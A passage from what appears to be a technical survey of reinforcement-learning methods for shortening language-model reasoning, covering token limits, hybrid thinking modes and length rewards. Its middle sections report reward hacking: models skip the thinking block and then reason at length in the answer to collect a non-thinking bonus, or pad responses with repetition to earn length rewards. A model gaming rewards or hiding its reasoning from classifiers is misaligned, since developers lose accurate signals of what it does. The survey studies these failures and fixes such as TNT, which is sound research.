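| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% / 10,355 | 56.9% / 4,650 | 57.4% / 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% / 5,914 | 61.7% / 3,429 | 63.2% / 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% / 8,763 | 82.7% / 4,824 | 82.4% / 4,494 |

The first model lost no accuracy, but its developers had trained it only to imitate a larger model's outputs. Reinforcement learning tends to improve such a model, and DeepScaleR is the same model after more reinforcement learning. That improvement could hide a loss caused by the token limit. The other two models had already been through reinforcement learning, and both lost accuracy.

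The results also depend on when the team stopped training. It chose the checkpoint with the shortest outputs among those that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on older AIME problems. Training could cut QwQ-32B's average output length on AIME 2024 from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply once the length fell below a certain point.

Much of the text that training removed was probably padding. In the first model's answers to MATH-500, phrases expressing hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, phrases about checking became slightly rarer, and phrases marking calculation became slightly more common. In one case, the original model used 453 tokens to restate a problem that the trained model restated in 166.

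### The case that plain truncation is enough

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argue that developers have blamed token limits for losses that come from poor optimization. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens and found three faults in the usual method.

The first is noise in GRPO's advantage estimates. Liu and colleagues argue that these estimates become less reliable early in training, when the limit cuts off many rollouts. They divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily under GRPO, but with this change it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 points higher at a similar length.

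The second fault is a loss of variety in the model's outputs. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and a token that reaches the limit stops contributing to the update. Only about 1% of tokens reached it, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The team raised the limit on increases from 20% to 28%.

The third is a shortage of useful groups. At the start, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because every one ran past the token limit. Later, all 16 were correct on up to about 40% of prompts. The team discarded both kinds of group and sampled more prompts to fill the batch. With this step, response length fell at first and then grew back towards the 4,000-token limit, whereas without it the model settled at about 2,000 tokens.

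After 450 steps with all three changes, average response length on five mathematics tests had fallen from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Accuracy rose slightly on every test, for example from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024 and from 58.2% to 60.5% on OlympiadBench.

The remedies are more convincing than the explanations. Liu and colleagues argue that tight limits add noise, citing an average advantage variance of 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. But GRPO divides advantages by their group's standard deviation, which makes the variance exactly 1 in any group with both successes and failures, and 0 in any other group. If the team measured these normalized advantages, its figures only mean that 29% and 40% of groups were mixed. The accompanying proof also gets a step backwards, because it requires the average of one over the standard deviation to rise as rewards get noisier,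 when it falls.

The change to batch normalization may help simply because it reduces the relative influence of a lucky guess among 15 unfinished attempts. Under GRPO, the only success in a group of 16 gets 3.87 times the advantage of a success in a group where half the attempts succeed. When the whole batch sets the scale, the ratio is 1.9.

Discarding groups with 16 equal rewards more likely helps by leaving more informative groups in each batch than by removing pressure towards short answers. These groups produce no update, so they cannot teach the model to be too brief, although Liu and colleagues also say that the easy prompts do.

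The paper's broader claim, that the training method matters more than the form of the penalty, has better support. Three more elaborate length penalties, each combined with the paper's training method, gave different balances of accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than truncation. Truncation also required the least compute for training because rollouts stop at the limit.

A tight limit may still reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-7B is another model trained by imitation, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have improved it more. On the stronger Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, the method cut average response length by 55%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues blame the public training data, which they consider too easy for such a model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled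 down to 70%, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its responses were still 46% shorter on average than the original model's.

### Finishing in time without reasoning better

Accuracy under a tight limit can rise just because the model finishes more of its answers. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, provide an unusually clear test because their rewards ignored correctness altogether. One reward was simply

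$$R = -\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T$ is the length of the response and $T_{\max}$ is the limit, 4,000 tokens in the main runs. The other penalized the model's total uncertainty over its tokens, which also grows with length.

With the first reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 1.25% to a peak of 42.9%, while the share of responses it failed to finish fell from 98.3% to 47.1%. The team sampled 240 responses at each checkpoint and counted unfinished ones as failures, so these percentages imply the following numbers.

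| Model | Finished at start | Correct | Finished at peak | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 | 4 (57%) | 105 | 60 (57%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3 (75%) | 127 | 103 (81%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38 | 33 (87%) | 62 | 52 (84%) |

The share of finished answers that were correct hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from finishing more answers within the limit. The model may still have got better at solving problems, because the first answers to fit were probably for easier problems, and that share might otherwise have fallen as the model began to finish harder ones.

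The models could already solve many of these problems with a higher token limit. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% on AIME 2026 with 32,000 tokens and 9.2% with 4,000. Training raised its score with 4,000 tokens to 36.7%, recovering about half of the difference.

Under the same token limit, Qwen3-8B averaged 62.6% over six benchmarks when trained with an ordinary correctness reward and 63.1% when rewarded only for brevity, so rewarding correct answers added little for this model. Accuracy even rose for a while when the length rewards were shuffled among responses, so that a long response could receive the reward earned by a short one. The early gain is therefore hard to attribute to a reward that favors better reasoning.

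An empty response earns the maximum brevity reward, so the reward gives the model no reason to stop shortening its answers. Zhang and colleagues tracked this in a run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a 16,000-token limit. Over the first 65 steps, average length fell from 11,310 tokens to 8,015 while accuracy stayed at about 25%. By step 90, length had fallen to 954 tokens and accuracy to 8.3%, and by step 125 the model wrote nothing. The researchers could pick a good checkpoint only by testing accuracy against known answers.

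A token limit combined with a correctness reward does not encourage empty answers, and the pressure to shorten rollouts eases once most of them fit within the limit. But a developer who tests only at the training limit can mistake finishing more often for reasoning better. Testing both the original and trained models with a much larger limit helps distinguish the two effects.

### Shorter reasoning as a side effect

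Many methods for shortening reasoning combine a length reward with a training token limit far below the one used for the original model. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the limit alone. They took DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which its developers had trained with limits of up to 24,000 tokens, and trained it further with ordinary GRPO, a 4,000-token limit and a reward for correctness only.

Training with GRPO and a token limit, but no length reward, cut average length on five mathematics tests from 5,118 tokens to 3,775 and raised accuracy from 52.4% to 53.6%. LAPO, which uses an explicit length reward, reached 4,127 tokens and 53.3% from the same model. ThinkPrune reached 4,004 tokens and 53.4%, but it is nearly the same method, since it also uses GRPO with a limit and differs mainly in telling the model the limit. The comparison with LAPO is more informative, and suggests that studies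 of length rewards should include a run with the same limit and no length reward. Without one, they may credit the reward for reductions in length that came from the limit.

The side effect also appeared in subjects outside the training data. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's average output length fell from 4,860 tokens to 1,515 and its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. On the mathematics tests, accuracy became erratic and gradually declined as training continued, while outputs kept shrinking.

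Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the penalties on sound but unfinished reasoning. To fix this, they divide each rollout into steps and measure confidence in each step by the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. In failed rollouts, they set the advantage of the 30% of steps with the highest confidence to zero, so that the update does not make those steps less likely. In correct rollouts, they do the same to the 30% with the lowest confidence, to avoid reinforcing detours.

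This raised accuracy on the mathematics tests to 54.5% and cut length to 3,407 tokens, but made each training step 17% slower. Choosing the steps at random gave only 53.4%, so confidence seems useful for choosing them. But the gain over plain GRPO was less than one point, on a single small model.

### Whether models can still use a larger limit

A model trained under a tight token limit sometimes exceeds it. In Hou and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B trained with a 4,000-token limit averaged 8,787 tokens on AIME 2024. They take this as a sign that the model can still think deeply about hard problems, but the longer output alone does not show that the model benefits fully from the extra tokens.

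The results for DeepScaleR suggest that the ThinkPrune version loses some of the benefit of a larger token limit. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues allowed 8,000 tokens, and the ThinkPrune version scored 36.0% against the original's 33.8%. Hou and colleagues allowed 32,768, and it scored 37.2% against the original's 40.3%. On OlympiadBench, the ThinkPrune version also led at the lower limit (47.6% to 47.2%) and trailed at the higher one (51.4% to 52.7%). The two teams may have used different checkpoints and graders, so this comparison is only suggestive.

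*Budget Internalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B under token limits and then tested it with 64,000 tokens available. Training under a 4,000-token limit lowered accuracy by 9.1 points on GPQA and 9.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while an 8,000-token limit lowered it by only 2.2 and 1.0 points. The losses on AIME were larger. Making the trained model use more tokens did not restore the original benefit of longer reasoning, so stopping early does not fully explain the losses.

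The same study describes how a developer can leave the model unchanged and instead interrupt its reasoning to force an answer. At low limits, the original model often reasons until it runs out of tokens, so interrupting it can improve accuracy for the same total number of tokens. Hou and colleagues found that their trained models did better than interrupted originals at equal length, so training may still be worthwhile for a developer who will always run the model under a tight limit.

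In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), every trained version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored below the original on all five benchmarks when allowed 16,384 tokens. One version averaged between 1,378 and 2,215 tokens whether the limit was 4,096 or 16,384. Another used every available token at both limits. Since the study varied the update method, it cannot show that a training limit caused either pattern.

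DLER's results are mixed when models use more compute by sampling several answers to each problem. A problem counts as solved if any of the sampled answers is right. The original 7-billion-parameter model and the version trained to give shorter answers both solve about 55% of AIME 2024 with one sample. With 16 samples, the original reaches 83.3% and the retrained version 75.2%, which suggests that the retrained version more often succeeds or fails on the same problems each time.

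The shortened model needs 256 samples to reach 83.3% accuracy. Because these run in parallel, they take 85 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for the original model's 16 samples. But at the reported average lengths, the 256 short answers contain about 830,000 tokens, roughly four times the 210,000 or so in the 16 long ones.

A tight limit may also prevent a model from learning methods that it will need later. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes mathematics training with a range of token limits. Accuracy on familiar kinds of problems stopped improving once the limit reached 256 tokens, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds kept rising up to the largest limits. The same pattern held when every model could use 4,096 tokens in testing. A developer who chose the limit by testing only on familiar problems would have set it far too low for unfamiliar ones.

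### Alternating and variable limits

Moonshot AI reports the same weakness in its own models. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), models trained under rigid budgets often cannot make good use of extra tokens on complex problems and fall back on shortened reasoning. The company calls this "length-overfitting". Its remedy, Toggle, switches between two kinds of training every $m$ iterations. In the limited phase, the reward is

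$$\tilde r = r \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\bar r < \lambda \ \text{ or } \ L \le \mathrm{budget}\right]$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\bar r$ is its average over the rollouts for that problem, and $L$ is the length of the response. A response over budget earns nothing, but only if the model already solves the problem more often than the threshold $\lambda$. In the other phase, the model earns the ordinary reward and can use the full token limit.

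Moonshot sets a separate budget for each problem once, at the start of training, using a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses. In the earlier example, correct solutions ranged evenly from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so a budget at the median would be 6,000. Reasoning would then earn 0.40 in the limited phase, twice as much as guessing. If the model began to guess anyway, its accuracy would fall to 20%. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, for instance, that drop would suspend the budget, and reasoning would earn 0.80 again.

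Moonshot reports that Toggle cut its K2 Thinking model's output tokens by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers on general knowledge tests. These results compare Toggle with the original model, so they do not show how much the alternation adds to the other two safeguards or how well it prevents length-overfitting.

Another approach is to vary the limit and tell the model which one applies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an effort setting that limits the tokens each rollout can use. A rollout that runs out of tokens earns no reward for correctness, and a linear length penalty favours the shorter of two equally good solutions. The report found that reinforcement learning extended the range of budgets over which performance kept improving, which is the opposite of length-overfitting. The training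 seems essential, because in *Budget Internalization*, models that had not trained with stated budgets largely ignored them.

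## Reasoning hidden in answers that are scored as non-thinking

A developer can also save tokens by letting a model skip its reasoning on easy questions. A *hybrid model* has a thinking mode, in which it reasons inside a marked block before writing a solution, and a non-thinking mode, in which it writes only the solution. With some hybrid models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, the user chooses the mode. Several research teams have instead used reinforcement learning to teach the model to choose, with a higher reward for a correct answer in non-thinking mode. The model can earn the higher reward without saving many tokens if it closes the thinking block at once and then reasons at length in its answer.

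### How the bonus works

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, trained small reasoning models with a method called AutoThink. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the thinking block, and the model normally reasons and then writes a marker that closes it. The team added an ellipsis after the opening marker, which made even the untrained model sometimes close the block immediately. If the first token of a response is the closing marker, the response counts as non-thinking. The basic reward depends on the mode and the answer:

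| Mode | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ when it reasons and $d$ when it answers directly. The expected reward is $p$ for thinking and $2d - (1 - d) = 3d - 1$ for answering directly. If $p$ is 0.90, answering directly has the higher expected reward when $d$ exceeds 0.63. The model should therefore answer easy problems directly and think about the rest.

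The reward program checks only the first token, so it scores reasoning that starts after the closing marker as a direct answer. Reasoning there keeps the accuracy at $p$ and gives an expected reward of $3p - 1$, which is 1.70 instead of 0.90 in this example. This increases the reward whenever $p$ is above one half. On harder problems, where $p$ is below one half, the penalty for a wrong non-thinking answer outweighs the bonus.

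Two other methods lack even that protection. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) gives a correct short answer a reward of 1, a correct long answer slightly less, and a wrong answer −1 in either mode. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus of 0.05 to every response that skips the thinking block, right or wrong. Under both rewards, moving the same reasoning from the thinking block into the answer never lowers the expected reward.

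### Long reasoning after the closing marker

In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AutoThink's published 1.5-billion-parameter model after each of its three training stages. On AIME 2024, the stage 1 model averaged 10,845 tokens in non-thinking answers and 11,976 in thinking ones. The non-thinking answers were therefore only 9% shorter, even though a model that chooses its mode well should skip the thinking block mainly on easier problems.

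In one example, a problem about a woman who walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop, the AutoThink model closed the thinking block with its first token, then reasoned with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It also wrote the closing marker a second time, as if it had just finished thinking. Its answer, 204 minutes, was correct, so the response qualified for a reward of 2 instead of 1.

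The gap widened after stage 1, which is an intermediate checkpoint. By stage 3, which adds a length penalty for correct answers, non-thinking answers to AIME 2024 averaged 4,537 tokens and thinking answers averaged 10,655. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still reason after the closing marker, and they list this reward hacking as a limitation of the method.

### A separate limit for each question

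Gan and colleagues' fix, called TNT, limits the length of non-thinking answers. It bases the limit on the length of the solution part of thinking-mode responses to the same question. Gan and colleagues assume that a reasoning model has finished thinking by the time it writes its solution, so the solution should be about as long as a direct answer with no hidden reasoning.

At each training step, the policy produces several responses to a question, and the program sorts them into modes by their first token. For each thinking response, it counts only the tokens after the closing marker. It averages these counts and doubles the result:

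$$L_{\text{non-thinking}} = 2 \times \mathrm{mean}(\text{solution lengths})$$

The multiplier of 2 allows direct answers that are somewhat longer than average. If every response to the question is non-thinking, the program has no solutions to measure, so it uses a limit of 1,000 tokens.

Thinking responses then earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, as in AutoThink. Non-thinking responses within the limit earn 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, while those over the limit earn −2 either way. GRPO updates the policy using these rewards.

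On a problem about a continued fraction, for example, the original model used 1,342 tokens to think and 479 to write its solution. If solutions to that problem averaged 479 tokens, the limit would be 958. The trained model answered in non-thinking mode with 579 tokens.

The assumption about solutions is weaker for small models. Zhang and colleagues searched the solution parts of ordinary thinking responses for words that mark reasoning, and found such words in 9.5% of solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Gan and colleagues also used. Those solutions averaged 1,799 tokens, and doubling that length would leave plenty of room for hidden reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.7% and 321 tokens.

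A policy could also loosen the limit by writing longer solutions in thinking mode, but GRPO does not directly reinforce this because the longer solution earns no extra reward itself. If it lets non-thinking responses in the same group score higher, it raises the group's average, which lowers its own advantage.

### What TNT changed

To measure gaming, Gan and colleagues counted non-thinking answers that contained words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check". The TNT model's rate stayed below 10% on every test. A model can reason without these words, so the count may miss some cases. But the reward did not penalize the words, so training gave the model no direct reason to replace them with synonyms.

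The clearest evidence comes from a run in which the team removed the limit but kept the bonus. The table gives the average share of non-thinking answers that contained such words on three tests.

| Training step | Without the limit | With TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

Without the limit, nearly every non-thinking answer eventually contained visible reasoning. Non-thinking answers to the training problems also grew much longer, which supports the word count.

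Gan and colleagues compared TNT with the other published models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, Minerva and OlympiadBench. All the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the averages weight each test equally.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens, all answers | Tokens, non-thinking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 12,736 | none |
| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 402 |
| AdaptThink, bonus of 0.05 | 36.1% | 5,104 | 2,281 |
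| AutoThink, stage 3 | 40.0% | 6,352 | 2,570 |
| TNT | 41.0% | 5,893 | 837 |

TNT cut total tokens by 54% and raised accuracy by four points. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut tokens by 52% and raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.2%. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, it cut tokens by 41% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 43.5%. It also saved tokens on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where the smaller model used 8,803 tokens instead of 17,343 and lost one point of accuracy.

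Much of the saving came from shorter thinking rather than from switching modes, even though the new limit applies only to non-thinking answers. On AIME 2024, the small TNT model answered in non-thinking mode only 1.7% of the time, yet its average length fell from 16,865 tokens to 8,537.

Part of this may be a side effect of the 16,000-token training limit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO with the same limit and no bonus shortened MATH-500 responses from about 4,900 tokens to 3,500 before they began to grow again. However, Gan and colleagues saw no lasting reduction on AIME 2024 in the run without the per-question limit, so the training limit cannot be the whole explanation. Hidden reasoning may have kept responses long in that run. A run that rewarded both modes equally would help separate these effects.

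### A uniform limit and a supervised start

Gan and colleagues report that AdaptThink also limits the length of non-thinking answers, but uses the same limit for every question. They argue that no single limit works, because one low enough to catch needless reasoning about 1 + 1 would reject ordinary worked solutions to AIME problems, and one high enough to allow those solutions would let a model reason at length about easy questions. By their word count, hidden reasoning was more common with AdaptThink than with TNT, but less common than with AutoThink.

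Zhang and colleagues had found little cause for concern in their own check. The share of non-thinking answers containing reasoning words fell from 8.2% before training to 7.9% after it for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and rose from 0.9% to 4.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's non-thinking answers averaged 826 tokens.

The difference probably comes from the choice of problems. Zhang and colleagues pooled answers from GSM8K (1,319 problems), MATH-500 (500) and AIME 2024 (30), so easy grade-school problems dominated the result. Gan and colleagues used harder tests and gave each equal weight. On AIME 2024 alone, the same AdaptThink model averaged 4,076 tokens in non-thinking mode. A developer who checks for hidden reasoning only on easy problems may miss most of it.

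Thinkless had the lowest rate of reasoning words and the shortest non-thinking answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate long answers from DeepSeek-R1 after one control token and, after another, short answers from a model that does not use a thinking block. The short mode therefore started with hardly any hidden reasoning for later training to reinforce, which may be why the bonus did less harm.

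This protection requires a large imitation dataset, which Gan and colleagues put at about two million examples, roughly 50 times the size of the reinforcement learning set. The short mode was also weak on hard problems. After imitation training on the largest dataset, the model solved 8% of AIME 2024 in short mode and 31% in long mode. The final model sensibly used thinking for all of AIME 2024 and only 13% of GSM8K, but it was slightly less accurate than the original model in Gan and colleagues' tests.

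### Settling on one mode for everything

Training can also fail in the opposite way, when the model uses one mode for every question. After this *mode collapse*, training can't compare the two modes because the policy no longer samples one of them. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, the basic reward quickly produced a model that always thinks, and adding a small length reward produced one that never does.

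AutoThink's remedy is to lower the rewards for whichever mode exceeds half of the batch. If three-quarters of the responses use thinking, a correct thinking response earns 0.5 instead of 1 and a wrong one gets −0.5 instead of 0. This keeps both modes in use during stage 1, but it also strengthens the incentive to hide reasoning. Thinking now earns $p - 0.5$ on average, while the same reasoning placed after the closing marker still earns $3p - 1$. Hidden reasoning therefore earns more once the model solves a problem more than 25% of the time, compared with 50% under the basic reward. This may be one reason the stage 1 model hid so much reasoning.

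In Thinkless, plain GRPO made the model collapse into non-thinking answers instead. Within 120 updates, the number of thinking responses fell below 10 in a batch of 1,024. Fang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's averaging over each response's tokens, which gives tokens in long answers less weight. The single token that selects the mode at the start counts about 20 times as much in a 500-token answer as in a 10,000-token one, so short answers have more influence on which mode the model learns to choose.

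The fix, DeGRPO, takes the mode token out of the average and gives it a fixed weight of 1/1,000, regardless of the response's length. With this weight, the share of thinking responses first rose, because thinking was more accurate, and then fell as short answers improved. With a weight of 0.5, the model sent problems to thinking mode before it had learned to solve them with short answers.

The published explanation is incomplete. Suppose that thinking gets a higher average reward on a given question, and that right and wrong answers in each mode are equally long. The short, non-thinking answers then have a negative average advantage and the long, thinking answers a positive one, so both push the policy towards thinking. Weighting them unequally changes the speed of the update on that question but not its direction.

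Unequal weights can still favor the short mode across questions. Easy questions have shorter answers, which count for more, and the short mode tends to earn more reward on these questions. Collapse can also happen without unequal weighting. AutoThink's loss gives every token in the batch the same weight, and its basic reward still led to a model that always thinks.

AdaptThink prevents collapse by starting half of the training responses with the closing marker, which skips the thinking block, and half with a common opening word such as "Alright". Otherwise, the original model would almost never skip the thinking block, so training could not reinforce skipping. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) first uses supervised training on 1.7 million examples, then samples both modes equally and computes a separate advantage for the mode token. *Stable Adaptive Thinking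 via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) also starts with supervised examples of both modes. It then adjusts the updates to offset large differences in length and avoids making correct long reasoning less likely.

### How much is habit

Models can reason in non-thinking mode even when they were not trained with a bonus for it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which was trained without this bonus. With thinking turned off, the model averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 and solved 24% of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens and solved 7%.

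The team also had another model judge the outputs of three Qwen3 models, and it found implicit reasoning in 92–100% of the non-thinking answers. This category covers any chain of reasoning in the visible answer, so it is broader than the hidden reasoning in the coffee shop example. The prompt shown in the paper also asks the model to reason step by step.

Words such as "wait" and "hmm" were much rarer with thinking off. Qwen3-8B used 184 of them on AIME 2024, compared with 12,184 with thinking on. If the number of responses was the same, the rate per token was about 24 times lower. Most of the extra length was therefore probably detailed working, with only occasional reconsideration.

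Supervised training alone can produce much heavier leakage. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B only on non-thinking answers and another on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking answers. On MATH-500 in non-thinking mode, the first model averaged 430 tokens and never used the reasoning words, while the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens and used them 64,622 times. The mixed model was also more accurate, at 77% against 53%. On the harder AIME 2024, however, it averaged only 854 tokens and used just one reasoning word, so this kind of leakage does not simply increase with difficulty.

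Four changes to training reduced the reasoning in non-thinking answers: using more examples, raising the share of non-thinking examples, drawing thinking and non-thinking examples from different questions, and teaching reasoning before mixing the two modes. Together, these changes shortened non-thinking answers on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and cut reasoning words from 5,917 to 522, while maintaining accuracy in both modes.

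AutoThink's results give a rough estimate of how much leakage reinforcement learning adds to such a habit. Tu and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after all three stages of training, forcing it to skip its thinking block. The table also shows the trained model's results with its standard thinking prompt.

| Test | Untrained, thinking off | Trained, thinking off | Trained, standard prompt |
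|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.4% / 1,256 | 83.7% / 2,127 | 84.4% / 2,679 |
| Minerva | 19.1% / 628 | 27.2% / 2,877 | 28.1% / 3,534 |
| AMC 2023 | 49.0% / 2,535 | 65.9% / 4,795 | 67.5% / 5,243 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1% / 2,426 | 44.8% / 5,143 | 45.4% / 5,726 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% / 5,793 | 32.7% / 8,668 | 35.0% / 9,862 |

With thinking off, the untrained model already wrote two-thirds as many tokens as the trained model on AIME 2024, but less than a quarter as many on Minerva. Averaged over the five tests, the untrained model's existing habits could account for about half of the trained model's answer length. These shares are approximate because the two non-thinking prompts differed. Turning thinking off had little effect on the trained model, which did almost as well and used nearly as many tokens as with the standard prompt.

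The bonus may not have caused the growth during training, because a reward for correct answers also encourages a model to reason after the closing marker, which makes those answers more accurate. Versions of AdaptThink trained with different bonuses offer a partial test. In Gan and colleagues' tests, non-thinking answers averaged 3,246 tokens with no bonus, 4,103 with a bonus of 0.02 and 2,281 with a bonus of 0.05. The version with the largest bonus had the shortest answers, even though it used non-thinking mode far more often and so probably on harder problems.

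These are single training runs, and AdaptThink's bonus is much smaller than AutoThink's. Still, they suggest that removing the bonus would not stop a model from reasoning in its answers. If a developer rewards correct non-thinking answers and does not penalize their length, the model can learn to reason in them because doing so helps it answer correctly. TNT's limit discourages hidden reasoning from any of these causes because it penalizes the length of the answer itself.

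## Filler and repetition when extra tokens pay

Training can also favor longer outputs, sometimes by accident. The reward may include a bonus for length or for hitting a target length. The training algorithm may average its loss over the tokens of each output, which weakens the pressure against long wrong answers. Or the reward may depend on only part of the output, so the model gains by expanding that part. In all these cases, the extra tokens can be filler.

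### Bonuses for length

Rewarding length can be justified. Many training setups penalise the model at every token for departing from its original behaviour, and these penalties add up over a long response. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes an "exploration reward" for length that offsets them. Training with this reward consistently produced longer responses with more detailed reasoning, whereas training without it worked only in some settings.

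But a model can earn such a bonus without reasoning any further. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and a limit of 6,144 tokens. Some runs rewarded length and others penalized it:

$$r_{\text{long}} = y + \frac{L}{L_{\max}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{short}} = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

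Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the length of the response and $L_{\max}$ is the token limit.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time in 2,000 tokens. Under the long reward, its expected score is 0.83, with 0.50 for accuracy and 0.33 for length. If it fills the response up to the token limit and never answers, it gets 1.00. The best strategy is to pad the response and answer just before the limit, for an expected score of nearly 1.50. A model that reaches the limit before answering loses only the 0.50 for accuracy.

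All three models quickly lengthened their responses until most were close to the limit. The share of responses containing a final answer fell to about 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest. Accuracy hardly changed among the responses that had one, so the extra tokens do not seem to have improved the reasoning.

Much of the added text was repetition. At step 37, for example, a model used 5,193 tokens to find 6#2 when $a\#b = a + a/b$, returning to a calculation it had already done. To measure the repetition, He and colleagues counted sentences containing words that often opened such loops. Their share was higher in steps 31–45 than in steps 1–15, and it rose most on questions where responses had grown most. The count is only a proxy, since the same words can introduce a useful check.

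Yeo, Tong and colleagues had reported similar behaviour in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). Their reward favoured shorter responses among correct answers and longer ones among wrong answers, to encourage more thinking on problems the model could not yet solve. With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, so the team added a penalty for repeated sequences of tokens.

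A target length creates the same incentive whenever the model finishes early. With the reward for 200-token summaries described earlier, a summary that is complete at 100 tokens scores 0.61 for length, and another 100 tokens of any kind would raise this to 1. Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* (2025) trains reasoning models to use a number of tokens stated in the prompt. If the model solves a problem in 500 tokens and the prompt asks for 2,000, it earns more reward by adding another 1,500, which could be careful checking or filler. The paper by He and colleagues cites *L1* but doesn't test it or report filler from it, so padding in *L1* is predicted from its reward, not observed.

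### How averaging favours long wrong answers

Even when the reward doesn't depend on length, GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.00025 per token if it is 4,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer only a quarter as strongly.

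Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which makes two changes. It divides by a constant $C$, such as the token limit, instead of the response's own length, and it no longer divides by the group's standard deviation. Each token's weight changes as follows:

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{C}$$

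where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. Tokens in two equally wrong answers to the same question now get the same weight, however long the answers are.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks. Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the averaging alone.

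The bias was apparently accidental. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, is defined with a sum over tokens, but Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations averaged over each response instead. They suspect that programmers carried the averaging over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

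Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect in PPO, where a longer failed response produces a smaller loss. PPO predicts the reward at each token, and a common setting makes the error in the final prediction count 5% less for each token back from the end. If the predicted reward is 0 and the actual reward is −0.5, the advantages add up to about −10. This averages to −0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens and −0.0025 over 4,000.

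To test this, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew. Fatemi and colleagues call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss drove the growth. However, a loss averaged over tokens would also fall if responses grew for some other reason. An accurate estimate of the reward would remove the pressure toward longer responses, because there would be no difference between the estimate and the actual reward.

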